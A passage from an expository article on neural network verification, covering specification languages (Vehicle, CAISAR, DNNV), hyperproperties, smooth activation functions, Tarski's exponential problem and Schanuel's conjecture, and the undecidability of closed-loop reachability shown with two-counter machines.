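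If a specification begins with "for all", the compiler first negates it and pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons. For example, "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3".

Solving the equations number by number would be slow, because Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n³ steps, or about 480 million for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. Vehicle therefore tries to solve for a whole array at once. In a robustness specification, the network's input x is a fixed image plus a perturbation p, so the single equation p = x − image gives the perturbation for every pixel. The compiler solves for rows and single entries only if this fails.

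It then looks for copies of the network that the query does not need and removes them, because an extra copy can increase solving time exponentially. For example, the formula "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" mentions f twice, but both times with the same input, so one copy is enough.

Daggitt and colleagues tested the compiler on three kinds of specification. It turned the ten aircraft requirements into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds, not counting type checking. For robustness and monotonicity, they varied the number of inputs between 100 and 6,000, and compilation time grew linearly. No compiler could do fundamentally better, since the queries themselves grow linearly. Compilation takes little time compared with solving, which can take hours or days. But when they forced the compiler to solve for every entry separately, robustness specifications became impractical even for fairly small networks.

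### From several queries back to one verdict

Sometimes a single query is not enough. Suppose a user's variable v appears in

(v = x ∧ …) ∨ (v = x + 2 ∧ …).

No single expression can replace v throughout, so the compiler produces one query for each side. The original formula is satisfiable if either query is.

Other disjunctions can stay inside a VNN-LIB 2.0 query, but they must also be split for the many solvers that do not support them. Vehicle's documentation page *Verifying a specification* lists the features likely to increase the number of queries as "if" statements, "and" under a "for all", and "or" under an "exists". The "and" has this effect because negation turns it into an "or". For example, requiring the small controller's command to lie between 0 and 0.6 leads to one search for a command below 0 and another for a command above 0.6.

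To recover a verdict, Vehicle keeps a tree that records how the answers fit together. Take the specification that the small controller never exceeds 0.6 but does reach 0.4 for some input:

(∀x (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ⇒ N(x) ≤ 0.6)) ∧ (∃x (−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ N(x) ≥ 0.4)).

The first half is true if its query, N(x) > 0.6, is unsatisfiable, and the second half is true if its query, N(x) ≥ 0.4, is satisfiable. A solver returns "unsatisfiable" for the first and a satisfying input such as x = 0.45 for the second, so the whole specification holds. There are always finitely many queries, so checking the original specification terminates if the solver terminates on each one.

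Daggitt and colleagues argue that each step of the translation preserves satisfiability, but they leave a formal proof to future work. Without one, a solver's certificate proves only that the compiled query is unsatisfiable, and the user has to trust that the compiler translated the specification correctly.

### Moving the formula into the network

CAISAR, a platform that Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, describe, handles the same problem in the opposite way. Instead of rewriting the formula to fit the network, it extends the network to fit the formula. In one of their examples, a specification requires

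nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

CAISAR builds a single network nn₃ that contains two copies of nn₁, one of nn₂ and the two additions. The requirement becomes nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, which an ordinary verifier can accept. For Vehicle's example, the same idea would give a network with inputs a₀ and a₁ whose first layer computes their sum and difference, so there would be no equations to solve.

The drawback is that the solver now has to analyse the added layers. Alberti and colleagues wrote the ten aircraft requirements in their original units, so CAISAR had to build the normalisation into the network. The solver PyRAT had settled six requirements in their usual normalised form, but with the extended networks it settled two and ran out of time on the rest. Another solver, nnenum, crashed on three because of a known bug, and its other answers stayed the same.

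A third solver, the Python version of Marabou, reported counterexamples to three requirements that should have none. It also reported one for a requirement in normalised form that the standard version of Marabou had verified. The researchers reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. The researchers probably would not have noticed it without a language that sends one specification to several solvers.

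Roy and colleagues object to merging networks for the more basic reason that engineers then verify a different file from the one they deploy. A solver given one large network also cannot detect that two parts of it are copies, so it cannot share bounds between them.

### Which formulas the languages reject

According to its documentation, Vehicle rejects surjectivity, ∀y ∃x f(x) = y, and the equivalent formula ∀y ¬(∀x f(x) ≠ y), even though the latter contains no "exists". But it accepts a "for all" and an "exists" side by side, as in the specification above, because each can have its own query. Users can write f(x) directly, so a network's output never needs a quantifier that would create an alternation.

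The restriction on quantifier alternations comes from solvers, which only check whether a query is satisfiable. The theory does not require it, since quantifier elimination decides specifications of ReLU networks with any number of alternations.

The documentation also excludes products of quantified variables, as in

∀x (x·x > 2 ⇒ f(x, 2) ≥ 0.5).

This is also a limitation of the tools rather than of decidability, because Tarski's procedure can decide this case. Daggitt and colleagues' algorithm already accepts nonlinear conditions on user variables, but few network solvers can handle the resulting queries.

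A less obvious rejection concerns user variables that the compiler cannot recover from the network's inputs. Take

∃a₀ ∃a₁ (a₀ > 0 ∧ a₁ > 0 ∧ f(a₀ + a₁, 0) > 0).

The equation x₀ = a₀ + a₁ determines a₀ once a₁ is known, but nothing determines a₁, so the published algorithm stops with an error. Yet some positive a₀ and a₁ add up to x₀ exactly when x₀ > 0. Quantifier elimination for linear real arithmetic (LRA) would find this condition on the inputs, because it can use inequalities as well as equations.

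CAISAR does not directly support alternating quantifiers, and it moves only linear arithmetic into a network. It does not move conditionals there, because few verifiers support the corresponding ONNX operator. It also requires the length of every vector to be known in advance, partly because a first-order formula has a fixed number of variables and cannot quantify over lists of arbitrary length. This is not a restriction for a given feed-forward network, because the network fixes the length of its input.

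The third well-known framework, DNNV, uses a language called DNNP. *CAISAR* (2022), the first paper on the CAISAR platform, notes that DNNP builds on Python, whereas CAISAR uses WhyML, a language from general program verification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes DNNP as lacking quantifiers, while Daggitt and colleagues write that users cannot place quantifiers freely. They add that both DNNV and CAISAR restrict how a formula may transform a network's inputs and allow only one application of one network. The second restriction no longer applies to CAISAR, which merges several networks into one.

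| Formula | Rejected by | Does a decision procedure exist for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating quantifiers | Vehicle, CAISAR, DNNV | yes |
| Products of quantified variables | Vehicle's documented version, CAISAR | yes |
| User variables that the network's inputs do not determine | Vehicle's published algorithm | yes, if the constraints are linear or polynomial |
| Conditionals built into the network | CAISAR | yes, by splitting into cases |
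| Several networks, or several runs of one | DNNV | yes |
| Vectors of unknown length | CAISAR | outside first-order arithmetic until the length is fixed |

A specification that compiles may still be undecidable or take a long time to verify. Vehicle does not check whether a solver supports a network's layers and activation functions, so users have to consult the solver's documentation.

### Specifications that compare several runs

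Robustness around one known input is easy to state because the correct output is known. Global robustness has no known output to compare against, so showing a violation requires two nearby inputs with different outputs. Neither input is a counterexample by itself. Logicians call requirements such as this one, which relate several runs, hyperproperties.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) turns such requirements into ordinary ones with two auxiliary networks. The first generates the inputs to compare, and each goes into its own copy of the network being verified. The second takes all the inputs and outputs and returns a number that is negative exactly when they violate the requirement. Both auxiliary networks are hand-built rather than trained, so that they compute the conditions exactly.

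For the small controller, suppose that moving the sensor reading by at most 0.1 may change the command by at most 0.1, wherever the reading starts. The combined network has two inputs, a reading x in [−1, 1] and a shift t in [−0.1, 0.1], and computes

R(x, t) = 0.1 − |N(x) − N(clip(x + t))|,

where "clip" moves any value outside [−1, 1] to the nearest end of that range. The requirement is R(x, t) ≥ 0 for all x and t. It holds, because the controller's graph never rises or falls with a slope steeper than 1.

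R can be written as a ReLU network. ReLUs can compute maxima, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and maxima can be used to compute minima, clipping and absolute values. The usual decision procedures therefore apply to R. However, R needs seven ReLUs, while the controller has two. In general, two copies of a network with n ReLUs allow up to 2²ⁿ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, compared with up to 2ⁿ for one copy.

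The same construction can also check other comparisons, such as whether two networks are equivalent up to a tolerance. Both networks receive the same input, and the last layer compares their outputs. For one notion of fairness, the first auxiliary network produces a version of the applicant for every value of a sensitive feature, and the second checks that all versions get the same decision. Boetius and Leue consider this notion too simple because a network that never receives the sensitive feature satisfies it, even if other features reveal the same information.

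If a global requirement is that every pair of nearby images must get the same label, only a classifier that gives all images the same label can pass, because a chain of small steps connects any image to any other. The requirement can instead limit how much the scores may change, as in the controller example, or the classifier can have an extra label for "not robust here", with inputs that receive it exempt.

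Boetius and Leue did no experiments, but they point out that researchers found global robustness infeasible to verify in 2017 and that specialised methods later succeeded. General solvers still struggle to compare network outputs. Alberti and colleagues asked whether the outputs of two networks with five inputs always stay within 0.125 of each other, and every solver they tried ran out of time. They also fed the output of one network into another and required the classification to stay the same when the input changed slightly. With a one-hour limit, two of three solvers timed out, and the third reported that the property does not hold.

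### Requirements with no formula over pixels

Many requirements for perception seem impossible to express in any of these languages. For example, a self-driving car has to brake when it sees a stop sign, but stop signs have no known definition in terms of pixels.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network stand in for the missing formula. They train a network g to recognise stop signs and require of the driving network f that

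if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

They call g a specification network. For a solver, this is another query about two networks with a shared input, so the theory does not change. If both networks use ReLUs, the query is decidable.

Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to handle such specifications and tested it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One specification required f to assign an image to a certain class whenever g recognises it as belonging to that class. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this, which the researchers suggest may be due to the low image resolution. The digit networks violated it in every query except one, which reached the 30-minute time limit. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and the traffic signs measured 16 by 16 pixels.

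A specification network can also describe which inputs are realistic. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and excluded images that it reconstructed badly. Without this condition, the counterexamples for the digit networks were mostly random noise. Xie and colleagues found the counterexamples much more meaningful after adding it, which makes them more useful for finding faults.

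A proof of the stop-sign requirement shows only that f brakes whenever g answers "yes". If g and f both miss a sign behind a branch, the proof is still valid, but the car drives on. A g that never answered "yes" would even make the requirement true for every f. Conversely, if g mistakes a red balloon for a sign, the solver may report a counterexample in which f did nothing wrong. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks are less likely to share mistakes. Even then, only testing can show how often g is wrong.

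### Specifications in plain English

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to write the specification rather than including them in it. A user might write that a classifier must still recognise a particular bird when its beak is hidden. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude") from that sentence. A second model, which locates objects from verbal descriptions, draws a box around the beak in the image. A program then generates an ordinary robustness query in which only the pixels in the box can change, and an existing verifier answers it.

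The language models correctly identified the object named in the sentence in 85% to 98% of cases and the operation in 95% to 100%. Locating the object in photographs of birds was harder, and the best single configuration found the right region only 55% of the time. At least one of the four configurations succeeded in 83% of cases, but a user would have to know which one to use. For tables of loan applicants, where each feature has its own column, the system found the correct column every time.

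The method only covers requirements about one given input, because the program needs an actual image to find the beak in. It also asks the user to approve the box before verification starts, and returns "unknown" if the user refuses. Elboher and colleagues write that their framework sacrifices neither soundness nor completeness, but this applies only to the generated query, so the user's approval is essential. If the user approves a box around a wing, the solver can return a correct proof about the wing instead of the beak.

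## What changes when activation functions are smooth?

Specification languages accept networks with any activation function, but every guarantee of termination so far covers only networks built from linear or polynomial pieces. Many controllers instead use smooth activation functions, whose graphs are curves without corners. The two most common are the sigmoid, σ, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh:

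σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

The sigmoid σ(x) rises from almost 0 for very negative inputs to almost 1 for very positive ones, and equals 0.5 at x = 0. The hyperbolic tangent is the same curve, rescaled and shifted to run from −1 to 1, since tanh(x) = 2·σ(2x) − 1.

Linear real arithmetic (LRA) can't describe this curve, because an LRA formula about x and y can only describe shapes with finitely many straight edges. Allowing multiplication doesn't help either. For large x, the distance from σ(x) to 1 is roughly e⁻ˣ, which shrinks faster than 1/x, 1/x² or any other power of 1/x. A function that polynomial equations and inequalities define can't approach a limit that fast unless it eventually reaches it, and the sigmoid never reaches 1. Tarski's theorem for polynomials therefore doesn't cover sigmoid networks. An exact formula for y = σ(x) needs the exponential function:

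y·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ.

### A true requirement that bisection never proves

Suppose a steering controller computes C(x) = σ(x) − 0.5, and an engineer wants a mirrored reading to produce a mirrored command, so that C(−x) = −C(x). This is the same as requiring the network

N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x)

to output exactly 1 for every x. It does, because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Half of the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. For readings between −1 and 1, the query is

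−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = σ(x) + σ(−x), y > 1,

and it has no model.

Interval reasoning can't prove this. On a box [a, b] of inputs, σ(x) is at most σ(b) and σ(−x) is at most σ(−a), which equals 1 − σ(a). The upper bound on the output is therefore

1 + σ(b) − σ(a).

Since σ is increasing, this is above 1 on every box with b > a. It is 1.462 for the whole range [−1, 1], 1.231 for [0, 1] and about 1.00025 for [0, 0.001]. A program that keeps halving the boxes gets ever tighter bounds but never closes a box.

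The same method succeeds if the engineer loosens the limit to 1.01. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so the bound on a box of width 0.04 is at most 1.01, and fifty such boxes cover the range. By the same estimate, a limit of 1.001 takes 500 boxes, and the number grows without end as the limit approaches 1.

Solvers can do much better than this by bounding each sigmoid with straight lines, much as they enclose a ReLU in a triangle. Between 0 and 1 the sigmoid bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at 0.5 and above the chord, the straight line between the curve's two ends. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the sum of the two sigmoids is at most

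1 + (tangent − chord).

The tangent is never more than 0.009 above the chord on this box, so the output is at most 1.009. By symmetry, the same bound holds between −1 and 0. This proves the limit of 1.01 with two boxes, whereas interval reasoning needed fifty.

However, the limit of 1 remains unreachable. Each time the solver halves a box, the gap between tangent and chord shrinks to about a quarter of its previous size. It never reaches zero, because every piece of a sigmoid is curved, unlike the two straight pieces produced by splitting a ReLU at zero.

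### Margins

Branch and bound stops on most queries about smooth networks. Suppose the inputs come from a bounded range that includes its endpoints, and let M be the largest output on that range. The specification is that the output never exceeds a limit c.

If c is above M, the specification holds with a margin. The bounds become tight as the boxes shrink, so every box eventually closes. If c is below M, some input violates the specification, and so do all inputs close enough to it. A program that tests the midpoint of every box eventually finds one. The search runs forever only if c equals M.

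An exact tie is very unlikely when the limit is a number chosen for engineering reasons, such as 0.6. But some requirements can only hold as exact ties. Equivalence of two networks requires the difference between their outputs to be exactly 0, and symmetry requires two commands to cancel exactly. When such a requirement holds, there is no margin at any input. An engineer can often avoid the problem by requiring equality only up to a small tolerance, which is usually all the application needs.

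Approximation can't determine whether a network meets a specification when the output exactly equals the bound. The network N outputs exactly 1 on every input, so it satisfies "the output is at most 1" and violates "the output is below 1". A program that only bounds the output between 0.999999 and 1.000001 can't establish either result, however many digits it adds.

Isac and colleagues studied networks with smooth activation functions in 2023 and knew of no algorithm that always terminates with the correct answer on them. Existing methods either approximated the network or could return without an answer.

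### Loosening every constraint by δ

In 2012, Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed changing the question so that a procedure can always answer it. The user supplies a query and a small positive number δ, and the procedure returns one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the query has no model, or
- "δ-satisfiable", which means that the query has a model after every constraint is loosened by δ.

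Loosening turns y > 1 into y > 1 − δ, and an equation such as p = σ(x) into the condition that p and σ(x) differ by at most δ. If the original query has no model but the loosened one does, the procedure may return either answer. This freedom makes termination possible because the procedure never has to detect an exact tie. The method needs bounded variables and functions that a computer can approximate to any precision, such as the sigmoid.

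An "unsatisfiable" answer still proves that the original query has no solution. A "δ-satisfiable" answer is weaker because it only means that the loosened query has one. For the query y > 1 and δ = 0.01, the procedure may return "δ-satisfiable" with x = 0 and y = 1, which satisfies the loosened condition y > 0.99. Running the network at x = 0 gives exactly 1, so this is not a counterexample. The answer doesn't prove that no counterexample exists either, and a smaller δ leads to the same result.

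The engineer can run the network on the returned input. If the input violates the specification, it is an ordinary counterexample. If not, the engineer can repeat the check with a smaller δ. Like branch and bound, this loop can run forever when the specification holds with no margin.

δ also has to be much smaller than the margin. In the example, a solver uses the variables p and q for the outputs of the two sigmoids, so it loosens three equations (for p, q and y) as well as the limit. With δ = 0.01, these allowances add up to 0.04. The procedure may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" for a limit of 1.03, although the true output is 0.03 below it. In a deep network, large weights can magnify the allowances from earlier layers.

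Another option is to allow an error only at the network's output. Isac and colleagues show how to move a whole query into the network, so that a single output is at least 0 for some input exactly when the query has a model. For instance, a and b are both at least 0 exactly when

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0.

A strict condition such as y > 1 needs an extra input s between 0 and 1, excluding 0, and becomes y − 1 − s ≥ 0. The new network is larger only by an amount proportional to the length of the formula. Earlier research showed that deciding such a question up to an error ε is NP-complete for activation functions of bounded slope, including ReLU and sigmoid. By this measure, approximate answers about sigmoid networks are no harder to compute than exact answers about ReLU networks. However, an approximate check can still accept y = 1, which violates y > 1, because an error of ε allows y − 1 −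 s to be as low as −ε, and setting s = ε gives that value.

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, obtain δ-decisions for sigmoid networks by replacing the exponential function with a differential equation. The slope of the sigmoid at any point is σ(x)·(1 − σ(x)), which contains no exponential. To compute σ(x), they therefore start a quantity g at 0.5 and let it change at the rate

x·g·(1 − g)

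for one unit of artificial time. At the end, g equals σ(x). For x = 1, it grows from 0.5 to 0.731. Each layer of the network becomes one such phase, and existing tools for differential equations can bound the result.

dReach, the tool that gives the δ-guarantee, handled only a few dozen variables in their examples. They mostly used Flow\*, which handled layers with a few hundred neurons but is not guaranteed to decide every query. They also compared Flow\* with a method that approximates each sigmoid by straight pieces and passes the result to an optimisation program. At similar precision, that method was faster on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while that of Flow\* grew linearly.

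### Tarski's exponential function problem

Numerical methods fail only on exact ties, which leaves the question of whether an exact method can decide them. Isac and colleagues proved that, for a certain set of activation functions, this question is equivalent to Tarski's problem from the 1950s, whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order stays decidable with the exponential function added.

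The set of activation functions consists of ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the less common NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Queries about networks with these functions are decidable if and only if Tarski's extended theory is decidable.

It is easy to see that a procedure for Tarski's theory would be enough to verify networks. One rewrites each activation as an equation with exponentials. The query about N becomes

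p·(1 + eˣ) = eˣ, q·(1 + e⁻ˣ) = e⁻ˣ, y = p + q, y > 1,

together with the range of x. Ivanov and colleagues had already used this translation for sigmoid networks.

The converse is more surprising. Someone who had only a complete network verifier, with specifications in LRA, could use it to decide statements about exponentials and products. The proof constructs the logarithm first. For x ≥ 1 it is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues combine three functions:

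σ⁻¹(x) = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2·tanh⁻¹(x) = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x).

Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

At x = 0.5, for example, this is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5 to four decimal places. No network in the set computes the inverse functions σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹, but a query can still use them. For σ⁻¹, it can declare an unknown input a and require σ(a) = x, so a must equal σ⁻¹(x).

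The same trick turns the logarithm into the exponential function, since y = eˣ means x = ln y. It also gives multiplication. For positive a and b, their product is the number c with

ln c = ln a + ln b,

and a few cases take care of negative numbers and zero. A verifier that accepts only linear specifications can therefore handle products of variables after all, once the network contains these activation functions.

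### Quantifiers and model completeness

One difficulty remains in the proof because sentences in Tarski's theory may alternate "for all" and "there exists", whereas a network verifier only checks whether a query has a model.

If formulas use only polynomials, one can eliminate all their quantifiers. This is not always possible with the exponential function, as shown by a counterexample that Berarducci and Gallinaro attribute to William Osgood. In 1996, Alex Wilkie proved the weaker result that every formula in the theory with the exponential function is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there exists" at the front. Logicians call a theory with this property model complete.

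This looks like exactly what the proof needs, but Wilkie's theorem says only that the simpler formula exists. Isac and colleagues knew of no method for computing it from the original. They therefore take a detour through a tamer function,

e(x) = exp(1/(1 + x²)).

In the function e(x) = exp(1/(x² + 1)), the exponent always lies between 0 and 1. Angus Macintyre and Wilkie had shown that a program can compute the simpler formula for the theory with this function, and that deciding this theory is enough to decide Tarski's theory of the reals with exponentiation. A query can express y = e(x) with its existing logarithm and multiplication by requiring b = x·x, a·(b + 1) = 1 and a = ln y.

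Bollig proves a version of the equivalence for specifications with arbitrary quantifiers. This version avoids the detour because each quantifier on one side becomes the same quantifier on the other. Together, the two versions imply that quantifier alternation does not affect decidability for these networks. If a procedure can decide every query for a violating input, then another procedure can decide whether every state has a safe action.

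The published proof depends on NLReLU, which hardly anyone uses in controllers. Isac and colleagues planned to remove it but did not yet know how. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, they prove only one direction of the equivalence, that verification is decidable if Tarski's theory is. If Tarski's theory proved undecidable, their theorem would leave open whether these more common networks have a complete verifier.

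### Schanuel's conjecture

Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that Tarski's theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which Stephen Schanuel made in the 1960s, is roughly that numbers and their exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that hold for an obvious reason.

The precise statement uses two notions of independence. Numbers are linearly independent if no sum of rational multiples of them is 0, apart from the one where every multiple is 0. They are algebraically independent if no polynomial with rational coefficients, other than the zero polynomial, becomes 0 when one substitutes them for its variables. For real numbers, the conjecture says that if x₁, …, xₙ are linearly independent, then at least n of the 2n numbers

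x₁, …, xₙ, eˣ¹, …, eˣⁿ

are algebraically independent.

Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues illustrate this with ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. These logarithms are linearly independent because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Their exponentials are 2, 3 and 5, which are rational and so contribute nothing to algebraic independence. If the conjecture is true, the three logarithms must therefore be algebraically independent.

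This matters for termination. Suppose a program has to decide whether a polynomial in ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5 is positive. It can compute more and more digits of the value until the sign is clear, but if the value is exactly 0, the program never stops, just as the boxes for N never close. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the value here can't be 0, so the program always stops.

Exact zeros do occur in other problems, and Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm has to recognise them. It can reduce any sentence with only "there exists" quantifiers to whether a single equation

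p(x₁, …, xₙ, eˣ¹, …, eˣⁿ) = 0

has a real solution, where p is a polynomial. To confirm a solution, the algorithm looks for a point that it can approximate as closely as it likes, and then for a proof that p is exactly 0 there and not merely tiny. According to the conjecture, an exact zero is never a coincidence, so there is always an algebraic reason for it that a systematic search will find. At the same time, the algorithm derives consequences from a list of axioms, in case the equation has no solution.

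Only the guarantee that the algorithm stops depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm might search forever on some inputs, but it would still never give a wrong answer. One can therefore run it before the conjecture is proved, although its value for now is theoretical.

Macintyre and Wilkie also proved that a weaker condition is equivalent to the decidability of Tarski's theory. When a system of such equations determines a point, there is always some threshold such that p must be 0 at that point if its absolute value there is below the threshold. The condition is that a program can compute a valid threshold from the equations. A finite number of digits would then settle every tie.

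Berarducci and Gallinaro give another proof that Schanuel's conjecture implies decidability. They start with the usual axioms for an ordered field and add that every bounded set a formula can define has a least upper bound, and that the exponential function is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0. If the conjecture is true, these axioms are enough to prove or disprove every sentence, so the theory is decidable for the same reason as LRA.

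Both problems were still open in the most recent papers on the subject. *Raising to powers on the unit circle* (August 2026) states Schanuel's conjecture as a conjecture, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) lists the decidability of the reals with exponentiation as a conjecture of Tarski's. Karimov and colleagues report that number theorists in the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture very likely true and extremely hard to prove, and that little has changed. Even the algebraic independence of e and π, which would follow from the conjecture, was unproved when they wrote.

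Adding the exponential function, the sine, and the constants π and ln 2 to Tarski's theory is known to make it undecidable. The sine causes this, because sin(πx) is 0 exactly when x is a whole number, so formulas can express problems about whole numbers that no procedure decides. The exponential function alone can't single out the whole numbers this way, because Wilkie's theorem implies that any set of real numbers defined by a formula with exponentials consists of finitely many intervals and points.

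### Networks with one hidden layer

For some sigmoid networks, there is a verification procedure that always stops, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true. Ivanov and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer, where each input is restricted to an interval and the condition on the outputs is polynomial.

Their proof gets rid of the exponential function by a change of variable. With z = e⁻ˣ, a multiple of x in the exponent becomes a power of z, so that for example

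σ(2x) = 1/(1 + z²).

If the weights are fractions, rescaling the inputs turns them into whole-number weights. With several inputs, each gets its own z, and the exponentials become products of powers. Multiplying out the denominators then leaves only polynomials, so Tarski's procedure can decide the query.

This settles the steering example. In terms of z,

σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1/(1 + z) + z/(1 + z) = 1,

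so the condition y > 1 becomes 1 > 1. A line of algebra proves what no number of boxes could.

The theorem assumes that e raised to the power of any bias, or of either end of a rescaled input range, is rational. Ivanov and colleagues call this assumption mild because an arbitrarily small change to the network can satisfy it. However, by the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885, e to the power of a nonzero rational number is never rational. A network's stored parameters are rational, so every nonzero bias violates the assumption. One could replace a bias of 0.1 with ln 1.105, which is about 0.09985, but the proof would then apply to a slightly different network.

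The assumption is unnecessary if the biases and the ends of the ranges are rational. Let D be a common denominator of all these numbers, after rescaling. Every problematic constant is then a whole-number power of t = e^(1/D). One can treat t as an extra variable and use Tarski's procedure to eliminate all the others, which leaves only conditions on the signs of polynomials in t. By the same 1885 theorem, no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients is 0 at t. Computing enough digits of t therefore always determines the sign of such a polynomial, and the procedure stops.

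The change of variable fails for a second hidden layer, because that layer applies the exponential function to the first layer's outputs. This produces terms such as exp(1/(1 + z)), which no power of z can replace. For deeper networks, Ivanov and colleagues prove decidability only under Schanuel's conjecture.

It also fails if the specification compares the output with the input, such as by requiring the command to stay within 0.1 of the reading. The formula then contains x itself, which equals −ln z, so the logarithm comes back. For the activation functions that Isac and colleagues consider, verifying such specifications is as hard as Tarski's problem even with one hidden layer. Their construction can give each activation its own input and use linear conditions in the specification to connect the outputs of some activations to the inputs of others.

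## What changes when the controller acts over many steps?

All the guarantees so far concern a fixed number of network runs, usually one. A controller runs repeatedly, so a requirement such as "the aircraft never gets too close to another" covers every future step, with no limit on their number. No procedure always stops with the right answer for requirements of this kind, even if the network uses only ReLUs.

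### A controller and its plant

Control engineers call the system that a controller steers the plant. The plant P takes the current state and a command and produces the next state. Together with the network N it forms a closed loop:

uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁), xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ).

Suppose the controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) drives a cart along a rail. The state x is the cart's distance to the right of its target, and a command u moves the cart left by u, so the next position is P(x, u) = x − u. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the command is x, and the cart reaches the target in one step. When x is between 0.5 and 1, the command is 1 − x, so the next position is 2x − 1. A cart that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.8, then to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

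At x = 1 the command is 0, and the cart stays there forever. The earlier output bound does not reveal this fault, because every command is still at most 0.6.

Reachability is the question of whether any initial state can ever lead to a bad state. For a fixed number of steps k, one can write this as a first-order formula. The obvious formula for all k at once would be "bad after 0 steps, or after 1 step, or after 2 steps" and so on without end, but a first-order formula must be finite.

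Researchers had long known that reachability is undecidable for a complicated enough plant, even without a controller. *ReachNN* (2019) gives this as the reason for computing only approximations, which are sets certain to contain every reachable state. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) showed that the problem is undecidable even for a simple plant that only turns each command into the next state.

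### Two-counter machines

Their proof shows that a ReLU network in a loop can run any computer program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A procedure that always answered the reachability question could decide this, so no such procedure exists.

Schilling and Zimmermann use a very simple kind of program, the two-counter machine. It has two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers from 0 upwards, and a numbered list of instructions:

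- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already 0.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is 0, and otherwise does nothing.
- STOP ends the program.

After every instruction except a successful jump, the machine moves to the next line. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer, because a counter can grow without limit and a single number can encode the computer's entire memory.

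Here is a program that never stops:

```
0: INC(0)
1: JZ(1, 0)
2: STOP
```

Line 0 adds 1 to c₀. Line 1 checks c₁, which is always 0, and jumps back to line 0. If we write the state as (line, c₀, c₁), the run is (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and so on. A reader can see that this program runs forever, but no single method can determine whether every program does.

### One instruction as a network

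The network receives the current line number and the two counters, and must output their values after one instruction. Schilling and Zimmermann build a small piece of the network, called a gadget, for each line of the program.

Each gadget first has to detect whether its own line is the current one. For line m, it computes

h = ReLU(line − m + 1)

a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

If the current line is m, then h = 1 and a = 1. If it is m + 1, then h = 2 and a = ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. For later lines the value inside the outer ReLU is negative, and for earlier lines h is 0, so a = 0 in both cases. (The expression h − 2·ReLU(h − 1) has the same shape as the small controller, which also rises to a peak and falls back to 0.)

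The rest of the gadget for INC(0) takes only addition:

new line = line + a, new c₀ = c₀ + a, new c₁ = c₁.

When the program is at this line, a is 1, so the program moves to the next line and c₀ increases by 1. Otherwise, a is 0 and the gadget passes its inputs on unchanged.

For DEC(0), the new counter is ReLU(c₀ − a), which can't fall below 0. A jump needs a value z that is 1 only if it is the line's turn and the counter is 0. Since the counters hold whole numbers, z = ReLU(a − c₀) works for JZ(0, j) on line m. The new line is then

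line + a + (j − m − 1)·z,

which equals j if the jump happens and m + 1 if it does not.

All gadgets run in parallel, and the network adds their outputs. A program with k lines has k − 1 gadgets, since STOP needs none. At most one gadget changes the input and the others return copies of it, so the network subtracts k − 2 copies of the input from the sum. In the program above, k is 3. From the state (1, 1, 0), the gadget for line 0 returns (1, 1, 0) and the gadget for line 1 returns (0, 1, 0). Their sum is (1, 2, 0), and subtracting (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0), the correct next state.

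The loop starts at (0, 0, 0), and the bad states are those with the line number of STOP. The loop reaches a bad state if and only if the program stops, so reachability is undecidable.

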